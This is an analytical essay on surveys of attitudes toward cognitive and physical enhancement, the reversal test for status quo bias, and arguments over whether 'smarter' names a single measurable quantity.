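*Bottom Up Ethics* (Bard, Gaskell and colleagues, 2018), the largest experiment on these questions, surveyed 11,716 people in ten European countries and the United States. Each participant read one story about work and one about university. In the work story, an employee in their mid-30s hears about a pill or a brain stimulation device that improves memory and concentration, with occasional insomnia as the only known side effect, and decides to try it. The researchers varied the character's sex, whether the character was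 doing well or badly, the type of enhancer and whether it promised an improvement of about 10% or 50%. Participants then said whether they would make the same choice.

People were somewhat more willing if the character was failing, which fits the general preference for restoration. They were also more willing if the enhancer was more effective, but raising the promised gain from 10% to 50% moved the average answer by only about 0.3 points on an 11-point scale. One might expect a much larger difference in the university story, which promised faster learning, because a student who learned 50% faster could finish a four-year degree in two years and eight months.

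Readers may have had moral objections that no benefit could outweigh. In an earlier German study by Sattler and colleagues, two out of three respondents said they would not take such drugs under any circumstances. But readers may also have paid little attention to the size of the improvement. Each saw only one version of a story, so nobody could compare 10% with 50%, and a percentage improvement in memory is hard to picture on its own.

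Bard and colleagues also asked people how far they agreed with 14 general claims about enhancement. Most (69%) agreed that achievements should come from people's own effort rather than pills and devices, and 66% wanted protection from pressure to use enhancers. Only 43% thought a safe enhancer should be sold as a consumer product, so safety can't be the only concern.

Sixty-eight percent of respondents agreed that trying to overcome the limits of body and mind is an expression of human nature, while 57% agreed that people should be content with their talents and not use artificial means to improve. At least a quarter must have agreed with both.

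Bard and colleagues combined the 14 claims into two scales of values, one protective and one favourable to enhancement. The scales explained far more of the variation in people's willingness to try an enhancer than the details of the stories did. For the work story, adding them raised the share explained from 1.6% to 27.8%. The researchers take this as evidence that values shape people's choices, but the result is less impressive than it looks because some of the claims nearly repeat the question. For example, someone who thinks enhancers should be available to everyone who wants them will naturally be more willing to try one.

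### Steroids, coffee and fuel

In the university story, people preferred the brain stimulator to the pill by about 0.3 points. This is odd if they want to protect the brain, since the stimulator sends electricity into it. Bard and colleagues suggest that pills may remind people of illegal drugs or of the controversy over medicines for attention deficit disorder. People who know little about an enhancer may judge it by whatever familiar thing it resembles.

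Forlini and Racine's focus groups tended to compare cognitive enhancers with steroids in sport and to consider both a form of cheating, unlike coffee. But some students, some parents and some healthcare providers in the groups saw the drugs as a study tool like any other. Some Australian students interviewed by Bell and colleagues also argued that enhancers were no more unfair than coffee.

Desantis and Hane interviewed 175 American students and found that those who used cognitive enhancement drugs defended the drugs by contrasting them with cocaine and heroin. Philosophers also group cognitive enhancement with doping in sport. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, lists blood doping and steroids alongside memory drugs as standard examples of enhancement.

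*Attitudes Toward Cognitive Enhancement* (Conrad, Humphries and Chatterjee, 2019) tested whether comparing a cognitive enhancer to fuel or to a steroid changes people's support for it. Participants read about an athlete, a student or an employee who used the enhancer. They were more supportive of other people using it when the text compared it to fuel, but the metaphor made no difference to whether they would accept it for themselves. They also supported its use by employees more than by students or athletes, perhaps because good work can benefit customers and colleagues, while exams and races have winners and losers.

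Conrad and colleagues also found that people were more willing to support enhancement for others than for themselves. If they mainly worried that rivals would gain an advantage, they should have been more willing to support it for themselves. Their reluctance to use it themselves looks more like concern for their own safety or identity, which a metaphor may be too weak to change.

The comparison between study drugs and steroids is a problem for the popular claim that people object to changing the mind. Steroids enhance the body, so people who condemn a study drug because it resembles doping can hardly be objecting to its effect on the mind.

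### The reversal test

Some philosophers suspect that many objections to cognitive enhancement are rationalisations, and that people mainly prefer things as they are. An irrational preference for an option merely because it already exists is called status quo bias. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect it in *The Reversal Test* (2006). Applied to intelligence, it goes like this:

1. A critic thinks that raising average intelligence would make the world worse overall.
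2. Ask her whether lowering it would make the world better.
3. If she thinks that lowering it would also make things worse, she is committed to saying that the present level is better than those on either side of it.
4. Ask her why. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the present level happened to be the best one, so if she has no explanation, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

Suppose a town council rejects a safe drug that would raise everyone's IQ by five points, because smarter residents would compete more fiercely. The council then learns that lead in the water is about to lower everyone's IQ by five points. If it thought that the effect on competition outweighed everything else, it should welcome the lead. It will surely replace the pipes instead, and then it has to explain why it would prevent a five-point loss but refuse a five-point gain.

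A critic could answer that change itself has drawbacks, whether intelligence rises or falls. Bostrom and Ord devised a second test to address this reply. In their example, a poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. People take a safe gene therapy that permanently raises their intelligence by just enough to make up for it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so everybody will gradually become smarter than they ever were. Almost nobody would say that people should then damage their brains to stay at the old level. A person who would let the increase happen has accepted the higher level, and needs a special reason to reject an enhancement that leads to it.

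### Replies to the test

One reply is that evolution may have set intelligence near the best level, because larger brains use more energy and make birth more dangerous. That would explain why raising and lowering intelligence both seem bad. Bostrom and Ord answered that food is now plentiful and that surgeons can perform caesareans. Evolution also favoured whatever helped people leave descendants, which is not the same as what makes their lives go well.

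Uncertainty about safety is harder to dismiss. The council's drug was assumed to be safe, but the safety of real drugs can't be assumed, and a person can reasonably refuse to risk a healthy brain for a small gain. The test doesn't rule out this objection, but a critic who relies on it must admit that she would take the drug if it were safe enough.

The test also misses objections that are not about overall consequences. A student who calls enhancement cheating objects to how someone gets ahead. She would object even if everyone were ten points cleverer, so she need not think the present level of intelligence is ideal. Objections like hers are common in the surveys. A critic who could not defend the present level could still have a good argument against allowing enhancers in exams.

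Others defend the preference for what already exists. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to keep a valuable thing even if they could replace it with something more valuable. Few parents would exchange their child for a cleverer one, and few people would call that a bias. This defence is strongest for traits that people cherish as part of themselves, such as kindness, and much weaker for rote memory, which the students in Riis and colleagues' study were fairly willing to change.

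Status quo bias alone would not explain a difference in attitudes to changing the body and the mind. The reversal test applies to lifespan too, since many people who don't want to live to 120 would be equally unhappy to die at 50. But the bias may help explain why people prefer restoration to enhancement. Immordino, Macis and colleagues found in *Human Enhancement Technologies* that describing a technology as enhancing rather than restorative reduced adoption by about five percentage points, as much as severe side effects did. Schelle and colleagues suggest that the bias makes non-users too negative about cognitive enhancers, but that users may be too positive, because people like to believe that what they already do is right.

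Caviola and colleagues (2014), in *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement*, argued that other biases could also contribute to the objections. People tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, judge harm from acting more harshly than harm from doing nothing, and trust whatever seems natural. All of these would turn them against enhancers. Optimism about one's own chances of avoiding side effects would have the opposite effect, but the article found more biases that encourage opposition than support. The paper was theoretical, so it shows that bias could produce the objections, not that it does. A biased person can also be right. Someone may distrust an untested drug merely because it is artificial, and the drug may turn out to be harmful.

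Scope insensitivity, one bias on their list, is the tendency to respond to what is offered and neglect how much of it there is. It would explain why Bard and colleagues' readers hardly distinguished a 10% gain from a 50% gain. If so, people may have understood that a pill could be unfair or inauthentic but not taken in how much smarter it would make them.

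## The view that intelligence is unlike strength

Strength can be measured in newtons and lifespan in years, so "twice as much" has a clear meaning for both. Forces can also be added, so two people who each pull a rope with 500 newtons pull with 1,000 together. IQ scores can't be added this way, because a score only places a person relative to other people. Test designers set the average at 100 and usually make 15 points one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. An IQ of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above average, and no population is large enough to give that rank a meaning.

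People who hesitate at the idea of a much smarter human may therefore be right to do so. They may have noticed that "much more intelligent" doesn't refer to a single quantity. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, the AI researcher François Chollet and the philosopher Devin Sanchez Curry each give a reason to think it doesn't.

### Kelly's many dimensions

In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), Kelly called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He thought people picture intelligence as something like loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end and a genius at the loud end, which makes it easy to imagine a mind beyond the genius. He compared this with the old idea of evolution as a ladder from fish to humans. Every living species has the same three billion years of successful reproduction behind it, so a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person. Kelly argued that there is no ladder of intelligence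 either. If there were, scientists could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, but he knew of no measure for doing so.

The comparison with evolution doesn't prove much, because a cheetah is faster than a tortoise even though the two are equally evolved. Kelly's case depends on his claim that thinking consists of many abilities, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and several kinds of memory, which can vary separately. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it put thousands of acorns but is unintelligent in other ways.

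On this view, "a smarter human" is an incomplete phrase, like "a better vehicle", because a listener still has to ask what the person would be better at. Kelly added that nobody can optimise every dimension at once, so a mind that did everything would do each thing worse than a specialist. An enhanced human might gain a squirrel's memory for places but reason more slowly. This trade-off is plausible for a brain that has to fit inside a skull, but less convincing for machines, since Claude, which produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Alpöge, is a general-purpose model.

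Even if intelligence has many dimensions, one mind could be ahead on all of them. A chef is better than a six-year-old at baking, frying and making sauces, so ranking them doesn't require a single scale of cooking ability. Superintelligence doesn't require a single scale either, because it is defined as better performance than humans on nearly all cognitive tasks. Kelly predicted that no single entity would do everything better than people do. He may be right, but his prediction makes sense only if an entity can be meaningfully compared with people in this way.

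Kelly seems to need the concept himself. The version of *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* on his site, The Technium, lists possible minds, including one that can create a greater mind, which can create a greater one still. This is very close to Good's ultraintelligent machine. Kelly also wrote that physicists "1,000 times smarter" than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. His point about the limits of pure thought is a good one, and the biochemist with the memory drug would still have to wait for her cells to grow. But the example is odd for someone who thinks that "smarter" has no single measure.

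### Why human abilities go together

In people, the abilities that Kelly separates tend to go together. Someone who does well on one IQ test is likely to do well on all the others, which *Street Smarts* (Curry, 2021) describes as one of the two most important findings of mental testing. Psychologists call the statistical factor that captures this pattern *g*. It predicts job performance better than any other psychological trait, except possibly conscientiousness. In everyday use, "a smarter human" can therefore reasonably mean someone who would probably do better at most mental tasks.

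Not every psychologist accepts *g* as a measure of intelligence in general. Howard Gardner, who argues that people have eight separate intelligences, thinks *g* is an imprecise measure of only two of them, the logical-mathematical and the linguistic. But those two are probably most of what a person needs to design a drug or a computer.

A more serious limitation is that *g* describes differences between people, not the effects of changing one person. Tall people tend to have both long arms and long legs, but a surgeon who lengthens a patient's legs does not lengthen her arms. Likewise, a drug could improve memory without changing reasoning. *g* also does not give a meaning to "twice as intelligent", because its supporters treat it as an interval scale, like degrees Celsius, on which 20 is warmer than 10 but not twice as warm.

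### Chollet's brain in a jar

In his essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, objected to picturing intelligence as a "brain in jar" that somebody could improve without changing anything around it. In his own summary, which Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he says that the brain is one part of a system that includes the body, the environment, other people and culture, and that the environment is currently the bottleneck.

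François Chollet asked whether a newborn human brain would survive for more than a few days in the body of an octopus, and pointed to feral children, who grow up without human company and never acquire language. On his account, a better brain would achieve little without better schools, instruments and colleagues, whereas a stronger man could lift a heavier rock in any century. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, answered him point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

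MIRI replied that people have walked on the Moon, which no octopus could do, and could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console. Nearly all children grow up among people, so natural selection did not favor brains that could develop alone. Feral children therefore do not show that such brains are impossible.

MIRI's other example was Go. Human players depend on a culture of masters and recorded games, but the program AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level in three days by playing only against itself. However, Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the program could generate all the experience it needed. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala points out that an AI can simulate Go perfectly but can simulate social life only as well as it already understands people. Drug research is more like social life than Go in this respect.

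Chollet also argued from history, in a passage that Mind Matters (2018) quotes, that none of the billions of human brains has designed an intelligence greater than itself on its own. This is true, but people working together have designed airliners, which no one has designed alone. The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains a person's influence, and gives the example of William James Sidis, an American child prodigy who never fulfilled his promise. Unlike Chollet, Barak thinks progress has accelerated because scientists use each advance to make the next.

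A 50-year study of more than 5,000 exceptionally talented Americans, cited by Sotala, suggests that differences in ability matter even among very able people, so the environment is not the only bottleneck. Among people in the top 1% of ability, 3.8% of the lowest quarter and 7.5% of the highest quarter held a patent, compared with about 1% of the general population. In a group selected for ability found in one in 10,000 people, 19% did. The most gifted children may also have had better teachers and richer parents, so ability may not explain the whole difference.

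### Is any mind general?

Chollet's most abstract argument was that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that no method of solving problems beats random guessing when one averages over all possible problems. MIRI answered that most possible problems have no pattern at all, while the real world is full of patterns. It compared three ways of predicting the flips of a coin that may be biased:

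- One rule always gives heads a 73% chance. It is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and hopeless for one that lands heads 7% of the time.
- Laplace's rule of succession learns from the flips. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) of being heads. That is 1/2 before any flips and 5/6 after four heads in a row. Within a couple of hundred flips it does nearly as well as the fixed rule on the 73% coin, and it can cope with the 7% coin too.
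- A person can also notice that a sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails. Laplace's rule would only settle on a one-third chance of heads.

Each predictor does well in a wider range of worlds than the one before. The person is more general than Laplace's rule, though neither is perfectly general and there is no unit for measuring the gap between them. "A smarter human" could mean someone who notices patterns that other people miss, just as people notice patterns that Laplace's rule does not capture.

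Chollet's later statements are more compatible with this. *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, by Towell, quotes a post in which Chollet denied that intelligence is an unbounded quantity like height. He called it a conversion ratio, roughly the efficiency with which a mind turns experience into skill, and said that increasing it is like making a ball rounder. But one person's ratio can still be higher than another's. Chollet also designed ARC-AGI-1, which he describes in a post quoted by Willison as the most basic possible test of "fluid intelligence", the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. His remaining objection is that human intelligence may already be near its upper limit.

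### What people mean by "smart"

Curry argues that to call somebody smart is to judge them comparatively good at solving the intellectual problems one thinks worth solving. People differ about which problems those are. The Chewa of Zambia, for example, regard obedience and cooperation as central to intelligence.

Curry's main example comes from Usenge in Kenya, where more than 95% of children suffer from parasitic illnesses. Robert Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko tested the children's knowledge of herbal remedies. This knowledge did not correlate with their abstract reasoning scores, and the children who knew most about remedies tended to do worse on English vocabulary. Many families there care more about healing than about school. An American teacher might therefore call a child dull while the child's uncle calls her clever, and Curry thinks neither would be wrong.

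On this account, "a smarter human" means different things to different listeners. Being smart is also relative to other people, so a drug that helped everyone equally wouldn't make anyone smart who wasn't already. Something like this may already have happened, since average IQ scores rose sharply during the twentieth century (the Flynn effect) and most people probably have higher IQs than their grandparents. Curry denies that this makes them smarter outright. He thinks each generation trained itself for the problems it cared about.

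But only the choice of problems is relative. Curry holds that once an interpreter has chosen them, it is an objective fact who solves them better. In Good's argument, the chosen problem is the design of better machines. The uncle in Usenge might not value this ability, but a machine that had it could still build its successor.

Curry's evidence also makes it less likely that ordinary people hesitate for Kelly's reasons. Researchers have found a notion of intelligence in every culture they have investigated, and people often call each other clever or stupid. They distinguish book smarts from street smarts, but they don't seem puzzled by the word "smarter".

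### Faster thinking and better thinking

Hutter and his colleague Shane Legg proposed a single measure that avoids having to choose an interpreter. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They give an agent (a person, an animal or a program) a score between 0 and 1 by averaging its expected performance across all possible environments, with more weight on simpler ones.

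The choice of weights can determine who scores higher overall. Suppose Ann scores 0.9 at chess and 0.3 at cooking, while Ben scores 0.5 and 0.6. With equal weights, Ann scores 0.6 and Ben 0.55. If cooking counts three times as much as chess, Ann scores 0.45 and Ben 0.575. The formula turns many dimensions into one, but someone still has to justify the weights unless one agent is better at everything.

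Thinking speed is much easier to measure than intelligence. A person who solved the same problems in half the time would think twice as fast, in the same sense that someone can be twice as strong. But speed isn't intelligence. Hutter writes that people are more intelligent than dogs, not faster. Someone who thinks faster than the world changes has more time to consider each observation and should make better decisions, but there may be a limit to what anyone can work out from a given amount of information. For example, thinking faster would let a perfect noughts and crosses player move sooner, but not play better.

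If intelligence has an upper limit, whether it "explodes" can depend on the scale used to measure it. Hutter imagines chess programs that approach perfect play, which scores 1. Programs that score 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 seem to be improving less and less, but converting each score I to 1/(1 − I) gives 10, 100 and 1,000. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, but he adds that a tiny advantage could still decide who survives or holds power, much as a fraction of a second can decide a race.

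### How much better than an expert?

Hutter doubts that humans are close to the limit but can't rule it out. Sotala approaches the question through research on expertise. He is concerned with AI, but his analysis also helps clarify what "a smarter human" could mean. Experts rely on mental representations, stored patterns they use to judge what matters in a situation and predict what will happen next. He describes a fire lieutenant who ordered his crew out of a house because a kitchen fire was too hot, too quiet and unaffected by water. The floor collapsed moments later. The real fire was in a basement the lieutenant hadn't known about.

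Experts also simulate events in their heads, but these simulations usually involve only about three causes and six steps, perhaps because working memory can't hold more. A smarter human might learn patterns from fewer examples and keep more causes in mind. People already differ a good deal in how well they predict events. In a large forecasting tournament, the best amateurs predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days away.

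The room for improvement varies by field. People become experts where events follow regular patterns and feedback is good, which is why chess masters and weather forecasters perform well and stockbrokers don't. A much smarter human might beat every chess master and still do little better than her neighbours at picking shares. The fields where people can become experts do change, however. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology.

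Sotala expects sharply diminishing returns to intelligence at some point, but sees no obvious reason for them to begin at the human level. The limits that childbirth and energy use place on human brains have nothing to do with how useful more intelligence would be.

### Is strength a single quantity?

The comparison between newtons and IQ is not quite fair, because it compares a single physical task with thinking as a whole. Repeating a list of digits from memory is a closer match for pulling a rope, and it also has a unit, the number of digits recalled. Intelligence is better compared with physical fitness, which poses many of the same measurement problems.

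Lifting, sprinting and endurance trade off against one another. A champion weightlifter's muscle, for example, would slow him down in a marathon. Officials can rank decathletes only because they have agreed on tables that convert results in ten events into points, and different tables could produce a different winner. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022) observes that physical fitness obviously exists, since the basketball player LeBron James would beat the blogger at juggling if both practised for a day. But if fitness meant average performance at a random place in the solar system, every human would score zero.

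Kelly also noticed the parallel, writing that no single machine can beat an average person at everything physical. Yet people still understand what it means to call a crane "stronger than a human", because they have lifting in mind. If they had to say which strengths they meant, "a stronger human" would become as vague as "a smarter human". Lifespan is the clearest case of a single quantity, although people may care more about healthy years than total years.

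The contrast with strength holds up best for the abilities that matter most to an intelligence explosion, such as inventiveness. If a drug doubled the biochemist's memory span from seven digits to fourteen, anyone could check. Nobody knows what it would mean for her inventiveness to double, though her colleagues would notice if she kept finding drugs they had sought for years without success.

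## What surveys show about physical and cognitive enhancement

All three explanations depend on people preferring physical to cognitive enhancement. When researchers ask about both in the same way, physical enhancement is usually more popular, but only by one to seven percentage points. In one American survey, faster thinking was slightly more popular than greater strength or longer life. The gap is large only when a survey compares brain surgery with a wearable machine. Physical enhancement is not always popular either, since a majority of Americans said they would turn down treatments that would let them live to 120.

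### An experiment with imaginary technologies

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Immordino and colleagues, who surveyed 5,556 American adults in October 2025. The sample closely matched the US population in age, gender, race and education. Each person read one vignette, a short description of an imaginary technology, and the researchers randomly varied four things about it:

- **Benefit:** younger-looking skin (cosmetic), resistance to respiratory infections (health), or better memory and concentration (cognitive).
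- **Method:** an implant that releases medication or stimulation, gene editing that affects only the person treated, or gene editing that passes to their children.
- **Purpose:** restoration or enhancement.
- **Risk:** a 1% chance of mild, temporary side effects such as a rash, or a 1% chance of severe, lasting ones such as neurological damage.

One person might read about an implant that restored normal memory after an injury, with a small risk of a rash. Another might read about inheritable gene editing that made people far more resistant to bronchitis than normal, with a small risk of neurological damage. Because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, they could estimate how much each feature changed people's answers.

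People then said whether they would adopt the technology if they could get it today. The researchers asked anyone who turned down a health or cognitive technology how large the benefit would have to be to change their mind. Those who said no benefit would be enough count as never-adopters.

| Response | Health | Cognitive | Cosmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would adopt the technology | 58% | 51% | 48% |
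| Never-adopters | 22% | 33% | Not asked |
| Significant ethical concern | 34% | 41% | 35% |
| Desired regulation (0 to 10), relative to cosmetic | +0.16 | −1.05 | 0 |

The seven-point gap in adoption between health and cognitive technologies falls to about five points after adjusting for implants and enhancing purposes. Both made people less willing to adopt a technology, and both appeared more often in the cognitive vignettes.

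These figures also mix restoration with enhancement, but the regression separates the two for implants with mild side effects. About 62% would have adopted the health implant for restoration and 55% for enhancement, a drop of 6.7 points. For the cognitive implant, the figures were about 58% and 50%, a drop of 7.9 points. The difference between the two drops is too small to distinguish from chance. If people found it especially disturbing to raise a mind above the normal level, the drop for the cognitive implant should have been much larger.

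The two technologies differed more in how firmly people refused them. About half of those who turned down a health technology were never-adopters, compared with about two-thirds for a cognitive one. An enhancing purpose raised the share of never-adopters by about eight percentage points, more than twice as much as severe side effects did. When asked to explain their answers, 26% of never-adopters mentioned moral boundaries, human nature or religion, more than five times the rate among people who would adopt. But only about 13% of never-adopters wanted to ban the technology for everyone.

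Cognitive technologies caused the most ethical concern, yet respondents wanted them regulated the least. Support for a ban, about 6% overall, was three points lower for cognitive technologies than for cosmetic ones, and respondents were more willing to subsidise them. Immordino and colleagues suggest that respondents worried about unequal access rather than safety, and so wanted cognitive enhancement to be more widely available. This can't be the whole explanation, because health technologies raised nearly as much concern about unequal access and attracted even more support for subsidies, but respondents still wanted them tightly regulated.

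### Infections, memory and salaries

The experiment was not designed to compare making people stronger with making them smarter, and no vignette offered greater strength. Its health technology protected people from infections, so many participants may have thought of it as ordinary medicine, like a vaccine. The other change to the body, younger-looking skin, was less popular than better memory, so participants did not consistently favour changes to the body over changes to the mind. They may have preferred whatever seemed most necessary.

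The cognitive vignettes also described better results in study, work and careers. About a quarter of the sample was 65 or older, and many of these people would have had little use for a promotion but were still at risk of bronchitis. A vignette about remembering names or following a difficult book might have interested more of them. In some versions college-educated workers would gain the most, and in others people with high-school skills would, but this had little effect on adoption.

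The comparison of never-adopters is even less reliable, because the researchers offered them different things. People who refused a health technology could ask for up to ten extra years of healthy life, while those who refused a cognitive technology could ask for a pay rise of up to 100%. Part of the 11-point gap may therefore reflect the difference between being offered years of life and being offered money. Some people might also resent being offered money to change their brains. The researchers offered nobody a larger improvement in memory, so the 33% figure does not show that a third of people would refuse cognitive enhancement however much it improved their thinking.

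### Synthetic blood, brain chips and exoskeletons

Pew Research Center's *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to ‘Enhance’ Human Abilities* (2016) compared strength and thinking more directly. It asked about synthetic blood, which would carry more oxygen and give healthy people greater speed, strength and stamina, and about brain chips, which would help them concentrate and process information. More Americans were worried about brain chips (69%) than about synthetic blood (63%), and slightly fewer were enthusiastic (34% compared with 36%). Some people were both worried and enthusiastic. According to BioEdge, a bioethics news site, people rejected such enhancements for themselves by about two to one.

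The two-point difference in enthusiasm is very weak evidence that people welcome physical enhancement but reject cognitive enhancement. The six-point difference in worry could be due entirely to the procedures, since a chip requires brain surgery and synthetic blood requires only a routine transfusion.

*American Voices on Ways Human Enhancement Could Shape Our Future* (2016) describes six focus groups that Pew also held, with 47 people in total. The discussions of synthetic blood were mostly negative, and many participants compared it to doping in sport. With brain chips, people worried about brain damage during surgery, chips breaking down, and hackers or manufacturers taking control of someone's thoughts. Several Christians compared the chips to the "mark of the beast" in the Book of Revelation. Some participants also feared a loss of personality, but many of the complaints were about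 having a device in one's head and would not apply to a memory pill.

Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) seems at first to support the popular claim much more strongly. This time the technology for strength was a robotic exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps manual workers lift heavy objects. While 63% of Americans said widespread use of brain chips would be "meddling with nature", 62% said widespread use of exoskeletons would be no different from other ways in which humans have tried to better themselves. In addition, 78% would not want a brain chip, and 56% thought the chips would be bad for society, against 13% who thought they would be good.

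But an exoskeleton is more like a forklift than like steroids, because a worker can take it off and it leaves the body unchanged. Gene editing to protect babies from serious disease is a better comparison for brain chips because it makes a permanent change inside the body. 52% thought that widespread use of gene editing for this purpose would cross a line, and 49% would not want it for their own baby. People were still more favourable to it than to brain chips, but its goal was preventing illness, which is the most popular goal.

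### Separating the goal from the method

Pew's 2022 survey also asked how people would feel about six changes to human abilities, without saying how the changes would be made. The table shows the share who said they would be at least somewhat excited about each one.

| Goal | Excited |
|---|---|
| Preventing serious diseases | About 67% |
| Processing information far more quickly and accurately | 47% |
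| Hearing far beyond the typical range | 47% |
| Much greater strength for lifting heavy objects | 44% |
| Seeing shapes and patterns in crowded spaces far better than is typical | 41% |
| Living decades longer | 41% |

Faster thinking tied for second place, ahead of strength and longer life. Its lead over strength is only three points, but strength would be ahead if the popular claim were right. The question was about enhancements for "some people", so respondents could be excited about an enhancement without wanting it themselves. Even so, many of the 78% who would refuse a brain chip must have liked its intended effect, or at least had mixed feelings about it.

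In the same survey, 77% of people favoured brain implants that would help paralysed people to move, so the objection to the chip does not seem to be about surgery alone. People appear to accept a risky procedure to restore a lost ability, but not to enhance a healthy one. Still, 53% said that a chip for faster thinking would be more acceptable if it did not require surgery, and 59% said so if people could turn its effects on and off.

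Sawai, Hatta and colleagues (2023), in *Human genome editing in clinical applications*, compared attitudes to different uses of a single method, gene editing. In May 2019 they asked 4,424 Japanese adults whether it was acceptable for any purpose, for some purposes or for none. Those who chose "some" then selected the purposes they accepted.

| Purpose | Editing before birth | Editing after birth |
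|---|---|---|
| Curing a life-threatening disease | 52.2% | 60.0% |
| Making bones and muscles strong | 10.7% | 10.9% |
| Acquiring high intelligence | 7.9% | 8.4% |
| Reducing the risk of obesity or weight gain | 6.2% | 7.6% |
| Acquiring an ideal personality | 5.5% | 5.0% |

Strength was more popular than intelligence by 2.8 percentage points for editing before birth and 2.5 points for editing after it. About a quarter fewer people accepted editing for intelligence than for strength, so the relative difference is not trivial. But the percentages include only people who thought that the purpose mattered, who were about half the sample for editing before birth. Including the 5% who accepted editing for any purpose, roughly 10% of all respondents accepted it for strength and 9% for intelligence.

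The gap between treatment and enhancement was about 40 points or more, much larger than the gap between body and mind. Support was also higher for intelligence than for resistance to weight gain, a physical trait. The phrase "strong bones" may have reminded people of fractures in old age, in which case some of them were thinking about preventing injury rather than creating athletes. Sawai and colleagues put the same questions to 98 members of the Japanese Society for Genome Editing. Seven of them accepted editing before birth for the physical purpose, and five accepted it for the cognitive one.

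The YouGov poll also asked about a single method, medicines, for both physical and cognitive enhancement. Almost two-thirds of people were willing in each case, and the two figures differed by only one point. Both were much higher than the Japanese figures. The reason is unclear, but medicines sound more familiar than gene editing, and the two countries may differ. Because results vary so much between surveys, it is risky to compare the popularity of a physical enhancement in one with that of a cognitive enhancement in another.

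### Which cognitive methods people accept

Acceptance depends heavily on the method, even when the goal is the same. In *Individual differences and motives for the acceptance of cognitive enhancement*, Grinschgl, Kohlmeier and Neubauer (2026) asked 203 people in Graz, Austria, whether they would use each of seven methods to improve their cognitive abilities, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

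| Method | Average willingness |
|---|---|
| Working memory training | 4.80 |
| Neurofeedback, in which people learn to control their own brain activity | 4.23 |
| Video games designed to improve cognition | 4.20 |
| Electrical stimulation of the brain | 3.37 |
| Drugs | 3.11 |
| Gene editing | 2.62 |
| Brain-machine interface | 2.31 |

The averages at the top and bottom of the table differ by half the length of the scale. On average, people were willing to train their memories but unwilling to connect their brains to a machine, although both were meant to improve the mind. The participants were mostly young and well educated, so the exact averages may not hold for other groups, but if the method of enhancement strongly affects students' willingness, it probably affects other people's too.

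Grinschgl and colleagues call the top three methods active, because the user has to practise, and the other four passive. Acceptance of the two kinds of method differed by about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for a psychological study. This may be because people want to earn their improvements, but the passive methods also seem riskier, and three of them act directly on the brain or genes.

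*Who Wants to Enhance Their Cognitive Abilities?* (Grinschgl, Berdnik and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier survey by some of the same researchers. They first classed a brain-machine interface as active because it required both an implant and intense training, but based on the 257 participants' answers, it belonged with drugs and gene editing. The training did not make up for the implant, which suggests that people care about what happens to their bodies as well as about effort.

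Japanese adults also preferred training to a drug, even though the training took longer and cost more. In *A Cross-Sectional Study of Attitudes toward Willingness to Use Enhancement Technologies*, Nakazawa, Mori and colleagues (2022) described two ways to improve concentration before an important exam. One was eight hours of training in a brain scanner, spread over four days, for about 40,000 yen. The other was a drug that cost about 10,000 yen and might have mild side effects. Of 1,258 people, 29.7% would use the scanner and 23.3% would use the drug.

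Nakazawa and colleagues also asked about using the same two methods to seem more cheerful at a job interview. Willingness was 30.0% and 23.6%, a gap of about six points between the methods, and almost the same as when the goal was concentration. The similar willingness to change personality does not fit easily with Riis and colleagues' finding that people would rather enhance abilities than traits they consider fundamental. People may not have seen a brief boost in cheerfulness as a change to who they were.

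Some departures from nature don't put people off. In the experiment by Immordino and colleagues, gene editing was more popular than implants, by about three points if the changes passed to children and four or five if they did not. These differences are nearly as large as the five-point gap between health and cognitive technologies. A survey comparing stronger immunity through gene editing with better memory through an implant could therefore show a gap of nine or ten points, with only about half due to the goal.

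The ranking of methods is consistent with a narrower version of the popular claim. People accept cognitive enhancement through training but not through gene editing or implants, which are the methods futurists usually hope will produce very large gains. The public may therefore be comfortable with slightly smarter humans but not with the methods that could produce much smarter ones. However, the same could be true of strength. Almost everyone approves of going to the gym, but many of them would refuse an injection that doubled their muscles.

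Enthusiasm for science fiction also predicted acceptance in both Austrian studies, though the effect was small. Examples of enhanced people may make enhancement easier to accept, but people who already like the idea may also be more likely to read science fiction. A person's own intelligence did not consistently predict whether they would use these methods. The 2023 study found that people who believed intelligence could change were no more willing to enhance it than people who considered it fixed.

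### Do people want longer lives?

In one survey, 56% of Americans said they would decline treatments to live to 120, which casts doubt on the popular claim that people readily accept longer-lived humans as well as stronger ones. HuffPost's *Radical Life Extension, Anti-Aging Prospects Draw Wary Response* reports that the median ideal lifespan in the same survey was 90 years, and that more than two-thirds of respondents chose an age between 79 and 100. Most people wanted to live somewhat longer than average, but still within the normal range.

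Young Europeans had similar preferences. *To Live or Die* describes a study by Bowen and colleagues of 715 university students in Austria, Norway, Poland and Russia. Only 25.8% wanted to reach 100, while 53% wanted to live into their 80s or 90s and 21.2% wanted to die before 80. Students have little reason to think carefully about old age, and some may change their minds as they get older.

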